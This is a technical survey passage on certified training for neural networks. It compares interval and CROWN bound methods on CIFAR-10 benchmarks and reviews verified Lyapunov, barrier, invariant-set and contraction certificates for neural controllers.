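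One is that the loss can jump, because CROWN's area rule switches the slope α of a ReLU's lower line abruptly between 0 and 1. In a simplified form of their example, x lies between −1 and 1, w is a weight, and we want a lower bound on 1 + ReLU(x + w). The true minimum is 1 for every w up to 1. CROWN chooses α = 0 and returns this minimum when w is just below zero, but chooses α = 1 and returns w when w is just above zero. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w increases past zero, and the gradients on either side do not reflect the drop. Optimising α, as α,β-CROWN does, would remove the jump here, but takes extra gradient steps for every bound.

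The other cause is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a line, the interval bound changes piecewise linearly, while a CROWN or DeepZ bound changes as a ratio of polynomials, because the slope b/(b − a) of each upper line depends on the weights. The degree of these polynomials can grow with every layer. For two hidden layers of M neurons, Jovanović and colleagues' formula gives a degree of up to 6M². Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent stops.

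A further experiment by Jovanović and colleagues gives better evidence for the effect of jumps than the comparison of five bounds, which differ in too many ways to separate these causes well. They took IBP and widened every interval by 1 on each side before each ReLU, which reduced certified accuracy on MNIST to 80.0 percent. They then let the widening vary between 0 and 1 in a sawtooth pattern as the interval's ends moved, which makes the bound strictly tighter but adds jumps. With one jump per unit, accuracy rose slightly to 81.8 percent, so the gain in tightness outweighed the effect of the few jumps. With a thousand jumps per unit, accuracy fell to 57.0 percent.

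They also tried to repair the tighter bounds by changing how the bounds enclose a ReLU. Removing the jumps usually made the bounds looser or more sensitive, and none of the repaired bounds beat IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) keeps the bound but averages the loss over random Gaussian perturbations of the weights. The average is smooth even where the loss jumps, so its gradient reflects a drop before the weights reach it. Estimating the average requires evaluating the bound repeatedly, which takes a lot of computation for large networks.

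Most successful methods have nevertheless kept using interval bounds. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, still describe training with tighter relaxations as consistently worse than IBP. The radius of the input boxes seems to matter, however, and Jovanović and colleagues had tested only large radii. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched automatically for the best training settings for CROWN-IBP. In the best settings they found, the weight on the CROWN-IBP bound fell almost to zero by the end of training at a radius of 8/255, but stayed higher at 2/255.

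### What IBP training does to a network

Interval bounds can work well in training because the network changes until they become tight. Mao and colleagues measure this with propagation tightness, the width of the smallest box containing the network's outputs divided by the width of the interval box. For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, an input box of radius r leads to output radii of

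|W₂W₁| r for the smallest box, and |W₂| |W₁| r for the interval box,

where the bars mean the absolute value of every entry and r is a vector. The smallest box takes absolute values after multiplying the matrices, when opposite terms have already cancelled. Suppose two hidden neurons both carry the input x. If the output is their sum, the two boxes agree and the tightness is 1. If the output is their difference, it is always zero, but the interval box still has radius 2r, so the tightness is 0.

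Two linear layers have tightness 1 only if, for each pair of an input and an output, all nonzero products of weights along the paths between them have the same sign. Under this condition, if a network has ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, only 19 of the 100 signs in the combined matrix can be chosen freely. ReLU networks have no single tightness, so Mao and colleagues compute it for a very small box around each image, within which no ReLU switches on or off.

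Under some assumptions about the gradients, IBP training provably increases tightness in linear networks. In experiments on CIFAR-10, it raised the tightness of a small ReLU network to 0.98 at large radii, while training on attacks barely changed it. The restriction on signs explains much of the loss in standard accuracy. On a four-layer network at a radius of 2/255, training on attacks reached 81.2 percent standard accuracy with a tightness of 0.001, and IBP training reached 63.0 percent with a tightness of 0.803.

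Certified accuracy on the training images rose steadily with network width, but it peaked at seven layers when Mao and colleagues increased the depth. The gains on test images were small. Doubling the width of a standard seven-layer network raised IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 55.85 to 56.18 percent.

### Between attacks and bounds

A network does not need tight interval bounds if a stronger verifier will check it later. Several methods therefore train mainly on adversarial examples and use bounds only as much as needed to make the final proof feasible. Their training losses may underestimate the true worst case, but the certified accuracy is still valid because it is computed only by the verifier that runs after training.

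An early method of this kind was COLT, which Balunović and Vechev published in 2020. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) describes COLT as training the network in stages. Each stage freezes the first few layers and computes a convex set containing everything they can output for images in the box. It then runs the attack inside that set and trains the remaining layers on the worst point found. The attack accounts for the looseness of the bounds because the set includes points that no image in the box produces. A penalty on switching ReLUs keeps the next stage's set small.

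*Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) argues that training on such points does not by itself make the set more precise, and that a bound loss should be minimised explicitly. COLT also takes a lot of work to tune, because each stage has its own penalty weight and training radius.

De Palma and colleagues replaced the stages with a single loss, which they call IBP-R. If IBP gives the j-th ReLU an input range from aⱼ to bⱼ, the loss is

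L = (1 − m) L_clean + m [L_attack + c Σⱼ ½ σ(−aⱼ) σ(bⱼ)] + c′ ‖θ‖₁.

Here σ is the ReLU function, θ contains all the weights, c and c′ are constants, and m rises from 0 to 1 early in training. The product ½ σ(−aⱼ) σ(bⱼ) is the area of the triangle between the ReLU's graph and its upper line, which is the smallest convex region containing the graph. The area is 1.5 for a range from −1 to 3, and zero for a ReLU that never switches. The penalty therefore reduces the remaining looseness in the verifier's linear bounds. The method uses intervals only to compute this penalty. L_attack comes from an attack on a box at least 1.6 times as wide as the one to be certified, so that training builds up a margin. Branch-and-bound then completes the proof by splitting the ReLUs that still switch.

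At 2/255, IBP-R reached 78.19 percent standard accuracy and 61.97 percent certified accuracy. COLT, run in the same code, reached 78.37 and 61.88 percent but took more than three times as long to train. At 8/255, IBP-R certified 27.87 percent and COLT 28.73 percent, while an improved version of IBP training from 2021 had certified 34.42 percent with a much larger network. De Palma and colleagues also tried dropping the penalty for images on which the attack succeeded, because no proof could exist for them. This raised standard accuracy at 8/255 by about one percentage point but slightly lowered certified accuracy.

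Leaving the proof to branch-and-bound makes verification slow. On the first 500 test images, excluding misclassified ones, it took an average of 113 seconds per image at 2/255, and 5.7 percent of the images reached the half-hour time limit. Yang and colleagues later cited COLT and IBP-R as support when they trained controllers on examples found by attacks.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), uses an attack to find an adversarial image, then uses IBP to bound the loss on a small box around that image, inside the original box. Mao and colleagues found that the tightness of the IBP bounds after training depends mainly on the size of this small box, rather than on the radius to be certified. Shrinking the small box improved both standard and certified accuracy until it was about 0.4 times as wide as the original. Below that, certified accuracy fell.

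A simpler compromise is MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023). It adds the two losses with weights:

L = m L_bound + (1 − m) L_attack.

The best weight on the bound can be very small. Melis and colleagues varied it between 0.0005 and 0.05 in a closely related loss, on a dataset with 200 classes. Lowering the weight at first raised both accuracies, but below a certain value certified accuracy fell sharply.

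Mao and colleagues compared the main approaches on one small network architecture, taking the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R from earlier papers. All accuracies are in percent.

| Training | Standard, 2/255 | Tightness, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only | 81.2 | 0.001 | not reported | 69.3 | 0.007 | not reported |
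| COLT | 78.4 | 0.009 | 60.7 | 51.7 | 0.057 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 78.2 | 0.033 | 62.0 | 51.4 | 0.124 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 | 48.2 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 | 42.2 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

On the small boxes, IBP-R certified the most images, although interval bounds on its network were about 30 times too wide. A light penalty in training was enough for branch-and-bound to certify these images. On the large boxes, IBP-R certified fewer images than SABR and IBP, whose networks have nearly tight interval bounds. How strongly training should tighten the bounds therefore depends on the width of the boxes the verifier has to handle.

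### Results up to 2026

By 2024 there were many certified training methods but few fair comparisons of them. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) reran the methods in one code library and found that earlier papers had systematically under-tuned their settings. Kaulen and colleagues (2026) went further, running 300 automated trials for each method and radius. They also criticised reporting only one setting per method, because every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy.

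The next table gives standard, then certified, accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. Kaulen and colleagues list two settings for each retuned method, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. They did not retune the last three methods, which are newer or use a different architecture.

| Method | 2/255, published | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, published | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
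| IBP (2021 version) | 66.84 / 52.85 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 46.29 / 33.38 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| COLT | 78.4 / 60.5 | – | 51.7 / 27.5 | – |
| IBP-R | 78.19 / 61.97 | – | 51.43 / 27.87 | – |
| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
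| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | – | 55.13 / 35.52 | – |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | – | 53.69 / 35.84 | – |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | – | 54.84 / 40.39 | – |

Tuning explains only part of the seven-point rise in CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255, because the published figure comes from a different architecture and predates the 2021 improvements to IBP training. Compared with the 57.11 percent that *CTBENCH* reports for CROWN-IBP, the gain is just under four points. Progress has almost stopped at 8/255, where Gowal and colleagues certified 32.0 percent in 2018 and the best ReLU network in the table certifies 35.8 percent. SortNet does better at this radius because its architecture limits how fast the outputs can change.

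All these figures are somewhat too high because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison to match earlier work. When they chose settings on separate images, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method.

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, has the best results among the ReLU networks at both radii, but its lead is about half a point or less, which Kaulen and colleagues regard as noise. AD-CERT first trains a "teacher" network on attacks alone. It then trains a second network of the same architecture to imitate the teacher's answers on attacked images, with an interval bound loss added. At 2/255, the teacher withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.41 percent of test images, but α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The second network withstood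 the attacks on 68.39 percent and was certified on 65.08 percent. Ten images are a small sample, but the result suggests that a classifier trained without a loss on its bounds can be robust in practice and still almost impossible to verify.

Attack-based training still reaches higher robustness when no proof is required. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives 74 percent as the best uncertified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, reached by a network trained on 300 million generated images.

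Longer verification helps less than these comparisons might suggest. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 and found the same best trade-offs. The shorter limit reduced total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours. They recommend that future training methods aim for networks that are quick to verify.

### What changes when the network is a controller

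Classifiers are certified one image at a time, so one failed proof among 10,000 images lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points. A stability proof, by contrast, needs every box in the region to pass. If any box contains a violation, the claim is false, and the designer has to retrain or choose a smaller region. Dropping the penalty wherever an attack succeeds, as one version of IBP-R does, is therefore harder to justify for a controller.

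Unlike an image classifier, which is trained on one set of images and used on another, a controller doesn't have to generalise to unseen data. It is trained and verified over the same region of states, and training can sample as many states from that region as needed.

Image classifiers also have far more inputs than controllers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, too many for splitting the input box to be practical, so verifiers have to bound the classifier over the full radius that the benchmark sets. A controller's verifier can make the boxes as narrow as it needs, so the results at the smaller radius, 2/255, are a better guide than those at 8/255. The case against tight bounds is also weaker for small networks, because CROWN's memory use is rarely a problem and the bound on its sensitivity is much lower, with a degree 6M² of 384 for hidden layers of 8 neurons and 1.5 million for layers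 of 500.

Interval bounds, by contrast, face an obstacle in control that classifiers can avoid. IBP training makes a classifier tight by removing cancellation between its weights, but feedback works by cancellation. In the earlier example with x′ = x + 0.5u and u = −kx, the propagation tightness of the step from x to x′ is

|1 − 0.5k| / (1 + 0.5|k|).

The tightness equals 1 only if k is zero, when the controller does nothing, or negative, when it pushes the state away from the target. At k = 2, where the verifier needed the fewest boxes, the tightness is 0. Training against interval bounds cannot make this loop both stable and tight, but it can still help by increasing the margin.

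De Palma and colleagues note that splitting the input region can quickly verify small networks with few inputs. Verifiers may therefore be able to handle a controller trained only on attacks, even though they could not handle the attack-trained classifiers of Melis and colleagues.

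## From solvers to cheap attacks in training Lyapunov controllers, 2019 to 2024

Yang and colleagues showed in 2024 that verifiers can prove the stability of controllers trained only on attacks, at least for systems with few state variables. Earlier methods that ended in a proof ran an exact solver inside the training loop, both to find counterexamples and to decide when training could stop.

### Counterexamples from exact solvers

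For continuous-time systems, *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020), which first appeared in 2019, alternates between a learner and a falsifier. The learner runs gradient descent on violations of the Lyapunov conditions at sampled states. The falsifier is dReal, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution). It searches for a state outside a small ball around the target where V is not positive or does not fall. If no such state exists, the proof is complete. Otherwise the falsifier adds the state it found to the training set and the learner continues. Because of dReal's numerical tolerance, some of these states don't violate either condition, but they are harmless as training samples.

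In Chang and colleagues' four examples, the solver, dReal, took 0.5 to 7 percent of the total time. These were favourable cases, since the controllers were linear and only V was a network. Even so, for the two hardest systems they had to relax the condition slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

On other tasks the solver became the bottleneck. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, reran the method on a pendulum. It succeeded in all ten runs without a torque limit, but in only two with a limit of about eight times gravity's maximum torque. No run produced a proof for either of the other two systems they tried, a cart with a pole on top and a six-dimensional model aircraft. dReal completed 167 checks in two hours in one run on the cart, and 394 checks in 24 hours in one run on the aircraft.

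A mixed-integer solver is better suited to networks made of ReLUs. It optimises a linear function under linear constraints, and some of its variables may only be 0 or 1. For example, a ReLU z = max(y, 0) whose input lies between a < 0 and b > 0 becomes

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ bβ, z ≤ y − a(1 − β), with β either 0 or 1.

If β is 1, the constraints force z to equal y, and if β is 0, they force z to be zero. Each neuron that can switch adds one such binary variable and doubles the number of combinations, so in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the size of the networks.

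In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) used this encoding for the controller, V and a network trained to imitate the physics. The solver finds the state with the largest violation in the whole box, and finds other counterexamples during the search. Dai and colleagues tried adding all of these to a growing training set. They also tried gradient descent on the largest violation itself, computing the gradient with the 0–1 variables fixed at their optimal values. This amounts to minimising an exact certified bound, but every gradient step needs a complete run of the solver.

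On a small box, the pendulum took 8 seconds with the growing training set and 224 seconds with direct descent. But for a quadrotor in three-dimensional space, which has 12 state variables, direct descent took about 66 hours, while training on the growing set had not finished after five days. Dai and colleagues suspect that this training overfitted to the listed counterexamples and caused violations elsewhere, but they don't regard the comparison as conclusive.

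The proof covers twelve state variables, more than Yang and colleagues reached, but it applies only to the network that imitates the physics. When Dai and colleagues simulated the quadrotor with the original equations, V sometimes rose, although the quadrotor still reached its target. A more accurate network would have been too large for the solver.

Wu and colleagues kept the original equations. They divided the box into pieces, bounded the dynamics on each piece above and below by linear functions, and passed this relaxed problem to a mixed-integer solver. When the solver returned a state that violated the Lyapunov conditions only in the relaxed problem, they split that piece further.

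They also used PGD attacks to find most of their counterexamples. Each round of training runs many attacks and calls the solver only at the end, either to complete the proof or to find violations that the attacks missed. They then repeated the training with counterexamples from the solver alone. On the pendulum, the average time rose from 8 seconds to more than 300, and the success rate fell from 100 to 80 percent. On a vehicle that follows a path, the time rose from about 10 seconds to more than 550, and the success rate fell to 10 percent. This is the cleanest comparison of the two sources, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

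The solver still had to do the final check of every round. Training took about an hour on average for the cart and 13 hours for the aircraft. The coding error described earlier invalidated the aircraft result, so four dimensions was the practical limit.

For networks without bias terms, Wu and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to compute a certified lower bound on V over the box, and one of their losses penalised this bound when it was negative. In the loss, they evaluated the decrease condition, which also involves the controller and the physics, only at single states.

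### Training on attacks and verifying at the end

Yang and colleagues removed the solver from training altogether. Their thesis is that "cheap adversarial attacks with strategic regularization are sufficient to guide the learning process", and that a strong verifier has to run only after training. Their loss has four terms:

L = Σ σ(g(x)) + c₁ Σ σ(V(z)/ρ − 1) + c₂ ‖θ‖₁ + c₃ Σ ‖x̂′ − x′‖₂.

Here g is the violation function from before, but with a weight on the distance by which the successor leaves the box. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ are positive, and θ contains all trainable weights.

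The sum over g covers all counterexamples collected so far and is zero once the condition holds at each of them. The term with c₁ enlarges the region. It covers candidate states z that the designer wants inside, and each contributes only while V(z) is above ρ. The L1 norm ‖θ‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, is meant to make verification easier. The last term applies only to output feedback and compares the observer's next estimate x̂′ with the true next state x′ at random states. Yang and colleagues observed that without this term, training could easily diverge and leave the observer unstable.

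Each round of training has four steps:

1. Sample states on the boundary of the box and use PGD to move them along it towards lower V. Set ρ to γ times the smallest value found, where γ is a constant above 1.
2. Sample states inside the box and use PGD to maximise their violation for this ρ.
3. Add these states to the training set, which also keeps those from earlier rounds.
4. Run gradient descent on the loss for several passes through the training set.

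The earlier example of a point in a square, with V the squared distance from the origin, shows what γ does. On the boundary, V is smallest at the middle of each side, where it equals 1, so γ = 1 would give the circle that touches the sides. V equals 2 at the corners, so γ = 2 extends the region to the whole square except the four corners.

PGD may miss the lowest point on the boundary and so make ρ too large. The proof is still sound because the verifier later checks whichever ρ the designer claims.

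Training on the full box from the start is difficult, so Yang and colleagues recommend in their code's documentation starting at a tenth of the final size and enlarging the box gradually, each time continuing from the networks trained on the smaller one. Dai and colleagues had done the same with their solver. If attacks still find violations at the end, Yang and colleagues advise lowering γ until they find none, which gives up part of the region to keep the rest.

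Yang and colleagues choose candidate states using the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical linear controller computed from the physics linearised at the target. LQR comes with a quadratic Lyapunov function, and they sample candidates from one of its level sets so that the candidates surround the target. Candidates spread irregularly over the box might pull the region in conflicting directions. For output feedback, they add to this function a quadratic term in the estimation error, also obtained from a linear design. Once the trained region is reasonably large, they can choose new candidates slightly outside it.

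The earlier methods relied on LQR more directly. Chang and colleagues initialized the controller with it because they found it hard to learn a good one from random weights. Wu and colleagues started from either LQR or a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues do not describe initializing their networks this way, but they still need a linear design to choose which states to aim for. Shi and colleagues consider having to select these states carefully a burden for anyone applying the method.

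### The penalty on the weights

The L1 term is the only part of the loss included to make verification easier. Yang and colleagues justify it in one sentence, saying it indirectly reduces the networks' Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast their outputs can change with their inputs.

If every input of a layer changes by at most r, each output changes by at most r times the sum of the absolute weights leading into it. These factors multiply from layer to layer. Interval bound propagation widens its intervals by the same factors in every linear layer, so smaller weights give tighter intervals. Smaller weights also tighten CROWN's bounds by narrowing the input ranges of ReLUs whose inputs can change sign.

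The penalty can tighten the bounds without changing what the controller does. Suppose two hidden neurons both output the state x, and the command adds them with weights 5 and −6. The command is then −x, but interval arithmetic gives it a range eleven times as wide as that of x. Weights of 0 and −1 produce the same command with a range only as wide as that of x, and they reduce this part of the penalty from 11 to 1. Training on counterexamples alone doesn't favor either controller, because both produce the same commands.

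The L1 penalty is a crude substitute for a bound, though. It penalizes weights that create margin, such as the gain k in the scalar example, in the same way as weights that only loosen the bounds. It doesn't depend on where the boxes lie or on whether a ReLU switches inside them. Training can also reduce it by scaling V down, which makes no box easier to verify. But it takes almost no computation. IBP-R combines the same L1 penalty with a second penalty based on interval bounds, which Yang and colleagues leave out.

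Yang and colleagues report no run without the L1 term in the paper, its appendix or the documentation of their code. Their experiments therefore support the combination of attacks and the L1 penalty, but don't show how much the penalty contributes. Other features of the setup could matter just as much, including the growing box and the small size of the networks. The controllers have only eight neurons in each hidden layer, and for the larger systems V is a quadratic function instead of a network.

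### Verification after training

All five main controllers passed verification with α,β-CROWN. The dimensions in the table include the estimation error for output-feedback controllers.

| System | Dimensions | Lyapunov function | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | network | 33 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | network | 39 s |
| Pendulum, angle measured only | 4 | quadratic | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | quadratic | 1.1 hours |
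| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | quadratic | 8.9 hours |

As far as Yang and colleagues know, their two output-feedback results were the first formal stability proofs for neural controllers of this kind. The output-feedback pendulum also had a much weaker motor than in earlier work. Attacks plus regularisation were enough for systems of up to eight dimensions, but Yang and colleagues say that dimension remains an obstacle to verification.

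The verifier runs more than once after training because ρ is found by bisection. In the pendulum example from the code's documentation, the search starts from ρ = 603.5 and ends with a certified value of 708.1, which takes more than ten runs at the precision used. For slow models, the code can run a lighter check during the search and one full verification afterward. By default, it also excludes a region around the target, 0.1 percent in size.

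To compare verifiers separately from training, Yang and colleagues also applied α,β-CROWN to models that they had obtained with Wu and colleagues' method.

| Model | α,β-CROWN | Mixed-integer verifier of Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 11.3 s | 7.8 s |
| Path tracking | 11.7 s | 13.3 s |
| Cart with pole | 129 s | 448 s |
| Aircraft | 217 s | 1,935 s |

The mixed-integer verifier was faster on the pendulum, where α,β-CROWN spent most of its time starting up, but about nine times slower on the aircraft. For the aircraft, both verifiers left out the states that Wu and colleagues' code had excluded by mistake. Bound propagation may explain only part of the improvement. α,β-CROWN runs on a GPU, while Wu and colleagues ran their solver on CPUs. Yang and colleagues' condition also requires less outside the claimed region, and on the pendulum and the path-tracking vehicle it certified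 larger regions for the same models without retraining.

Replacing the solver with attacks would not have been enough on the quadrotors without the new condition. Under the older condition, which requires V to decrease on the whole box, Yang and colleagues always found violations, including on the quadrotor with lidar. With the new condition, attacks on the lidar system soon stopped finding violations during training.

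Dai and colleagues had verified the older condition for a planar quadrotor on almost the same box, after about a day of training with their solver, so we can't conclude that no controller can meet it on such a system. Because they used one network for V and another for the physics, the two results aren't directly comparable, but a quadratic V may have been part of the difficulty.

Removing the solver made training fast, and verification then took most of the computing time. When Shi and colleagues reran the training code, it took 7 to 12 minutes on each of the five systems. For the quadrotor with lidar, verification accounted for almost 99 percent of the total time, and it certified a region that fills less than a hundred-thousandth of the box.

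Such long runs are also risky for the designer because the verifier may reach its time limit without finding a counterexample, and the training loss doesn't show what to change. The designer can allow more time, lower ρ, or raise the penalty on the weights and train again, without knowing whether the higher penalty will tighten the bounds on the boxes that failed.

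## Bounds in the training loss for barriers, invariant sets and contraction, 2022 to 2026

When a verifier runs out of time, it can still return the boxes it could not prove and their bounds. Training on attacks uses neither, but researchers working on other control certificates have used both. A barrier function proves that the state stays out of an unsafe set, because the function has opposite signs on safe and unsafe states and no trajectory can cross from the safe side. An invariant set is a set that no trajectory leaves. Contraction means that trajectories converge to one another. The work on all three is in continuous time.

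### Barrier training on the boxes that fail

Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, put branch-and-bound inside the training loop. They train a network h to be negative on all forbidden states, and claim safety for the states where h ≥ 0. At every permitted state, some command within the motor's limits must achieve

dh/dt ≥ −γ h(x), with γ a positive constant.

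At the edge of the claimed set h is zero, so this command stops h from becoming negative. Let q(x) be the largest value of dh/dt + γh(x) that any allowed command achieves, and d(x) the distance from x to the nearest forbidden state. The loss is

L = mean |min{d(x) − h(x), q(x) − λ}| + mean σ(h(x) + λ).

The first mean is over sampled permitted states and the second is over sampled forbidden ones. The first term is zero only if h ≤ d and q ≥ λ at every sample, with equality in one of the two. The equality makes h as large as the conditions allow, which enlarges the safe set. The constant λ = 0.05 adds a margin at single states but makes the set slightly smaller.

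No certified bound appears in this loss. The bounds only determine where to add training points. Every 20 epochs, the verifier covers the state space with boxes and bounds h with CROWN. It bounds the gradient of h and the physics separately, then combines the three ranges as if they were independent, which loses any cancellation between them. It splits each failing box down to a half-width of 0.005 and adds the centres of those that still fail to the training set. Wang and colleagues treat these boxes as violations, but a box can fail through looseness alone, and its centre then satisfies the condition. Training on that centre can bring q closer to its target margin, but no gradient reduces the looseness. (They also allow sampling as a way to find the range of the physics. A sampled range can miss the extreme values, and the result is then no longer a proof.)

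For a pendulum, they first trained a network with one hidden layer of 36 neurons for 200 epochs on fixed samples and found states that violated the condition. They then resumed training with the verifier in the loop, and the proof succeeded after 240 epochs. They do not show whether the extra epochs would have been enough without the extra points.

The whole run took 1,214 seconds. When an SMT solver replaced bound propagation, training reached its limit of 100 iterations after 5,312 seconds without a proof. The solver took 1.34 seconds per counterexample, compared with 0.004 seconds for the boxes. A method with no verification finished in 585 seconds, but violations remained at 0.0013 percent of test points.

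Their second system is a robot that moves in a plane among obstacles. It has four state variables, and the network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. They used h to correct the commands of a reinforcement learning agent, and the robot no longer hit obstacles during training. They give no verification time for this network.

### A barrier loss that is zero only when the proof succeeds

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, moved the bounds into the loss. The system is fixed and they train only the barrier B, which must be positive on unsafe states, at most zero on initial states, and falling wherever it equals zero. Their loss is

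L = σ(ε − lower bound of B on unsafe states) + σ(upper bound of B on initial states) + Σⱼ σ(ε + upper bound of dB/dt on piece j).

The pieces j cover the states where B is zero. This set changes with the weights, so each training iteration splits the state space again and discards every part where B provably has no zero. Since all the bounds are certified, a loss of zero is a proof and needs no separate verification.

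The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 benchmarks with two to nine dimensions, and its average time per benchmark ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and running a solver, was slower on nine of them. On an eight-dimensional linear system, FOSSIL took 47.7 seconds, compared with 1.0 for the method, and succeeded in eight of ten runs. But on a two-dimensional system with an exponential term, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and the method took 19.

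In an ablation, training succeeded more often when the pieces were narrower. On a three-dimensional polynomial system, a network with one hidden layer never reached zero loss with one round of splits per iteration, but always did with two. On the exponential system, the second round raised a deeper network's success rate from 0 to 90 percent. Apparently, the bounds on wide pieces were too loose for gradient descent to tighten them enough by changing the weights alone.

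This method is easier to apply to a barrier than to a Lyapunov function. A barrier's rate condition applies only where B is zero, and its margin can be positive at all of those points, whereas a Lyapunov function's margin approaches zero near the target.

### Bounding only the faces of a polytope

A box is invariant if the state never moves outwards on any of its faces. An n-dimensional box has 2n faces, so the proof needs 2n bounds and no splitting of the interior. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024) trained controllers to satisfy this condition. They used CROWN to bound the controller and the interaction-aware intervals of Jafarpour and colleagues to bound the closed loop.

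Many machines have no invariant box. If x₁ is a position, x₂ a velocity and the command is a force, then x₁ increases at the corner (1, 1) whatever the command. Harapanahalli and Coogan therefore cut off such corners with further faces. In their example the third quantity is the sum, so

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂, y₃ = x₁ + x₂, each between −1 and 1.

On the face x₁ = 1, the limit on the sum now forces x₂ ≤ 0, so the position cannot increase. The resulting hexagon is invariant under u = −2x₁ − 3x₂.

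There are many correct ways to recover x from the three values of y, and the bounds depend on which one the calculation uses. On the face y₃ = 1, the rate of change of y₃ is −2(x₁ + x₂) = −2. The standard least-squares formula gives x₁ + x₂ = (y₁ + y₂ + 2y₃)/3. Treating y₁ and y₂ as independent values between 0 and 1 then gives an upper bound of −4/3. Using x₂ = y₂ and x₁ = y₃ − y₂ instead makes the bounds exact on all six faces. Harapanahalli and Coogan describe the possible formulas by a matrix η and train it along with the controller. Training η tightens the bounds without changing the controller's commands, much as optimising the slopes α does in α,β-CROWN. They call η empirically crucial, though their tables contain no run with η fixed.

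The loss adds a certified term to any ordinary training loss:

L = L_data + λ Σᵢ σ(certified outward speed on face i + ε).

Once every bound is negative, the certified term is zero or nearly zero, and training can reduce L_data. Each training step already computes the bounds, so checking the proof takes almost no extra computation.

Harapanahalli and Coogan first tested their method on a segway with three state variables and 2 percent uncertainty in each physical parameter. Training took 11 seconds after 139 seconds of compilation. *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), which trains first and then verifies the boundary by sampling, took 2,758 seconds on the segway. The faster method certified a set with about a hundredth of the volume of *FI-ODE*'s. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect their set is smaller because they fixed the polytope's shape in advance, while *FI-ODE* shapes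 the set during training.

The second test was a platoon of vehicles that share one controller, with random disturbances of up to 10 percent in their acceleration.

| Vehicles | State variables | Faces | Compilation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 36 s | 7 s |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 64 s | 58 s |
| 16 | 32 | 96 | 128 s | 170 s |
| 22 | 44 | 132 | 264 s | 408 s |
| 28 | 56 | 168 | 478 s | 1,040 s |

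Training took 150 times as long with seven times as many state variables, which is a steep increase but far from the exponential growth of branch-and-bound. No verified Lyapunov result for a neural controller comes near 56 dimensions. However, the property is weaker than Lyapunov stability, because the vehicles stay within the polytope but need not settle at the target.

### A CROWN certificate in the loss for contraction

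In 2026, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller together with a function that measures distances. At each state x, a positive definite matrix M(x) assigns the squared length δᵀM(x)δ to a small displacement δ. Let J be the matrix of partial derivatives of the closed loop's velocity, and Ṁ the rate at which M changes along a trajectory. Neighbouring trajectories approach each other at a rate of at least c if

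S = MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM

has no positive eigenvalue. If, in addition, trajectories cannot leave the region and the region satisfies some geometric conditions, they all converge to one equilibrium.

They write M = ΘᵀΘ + aI, where Θ is a network with matrix output and a > 0. Bounding S directly is wasteful, because M occurs in it several times. They instead bound

A = a(J + cI) + Θᵀ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + cI)),

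which satisfies S = A + Aᵀ and therefore expresses the same condition. In the version with one state and a = 0, S is simply 2A. For Θ between 0.5 and 1, Θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, J between −1 and 1, and c = 0.5, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.5 for S but 0 for 2A. The true maximum is 0, so rearranging the formula removes all the looseness in the upper bound before training even starts.

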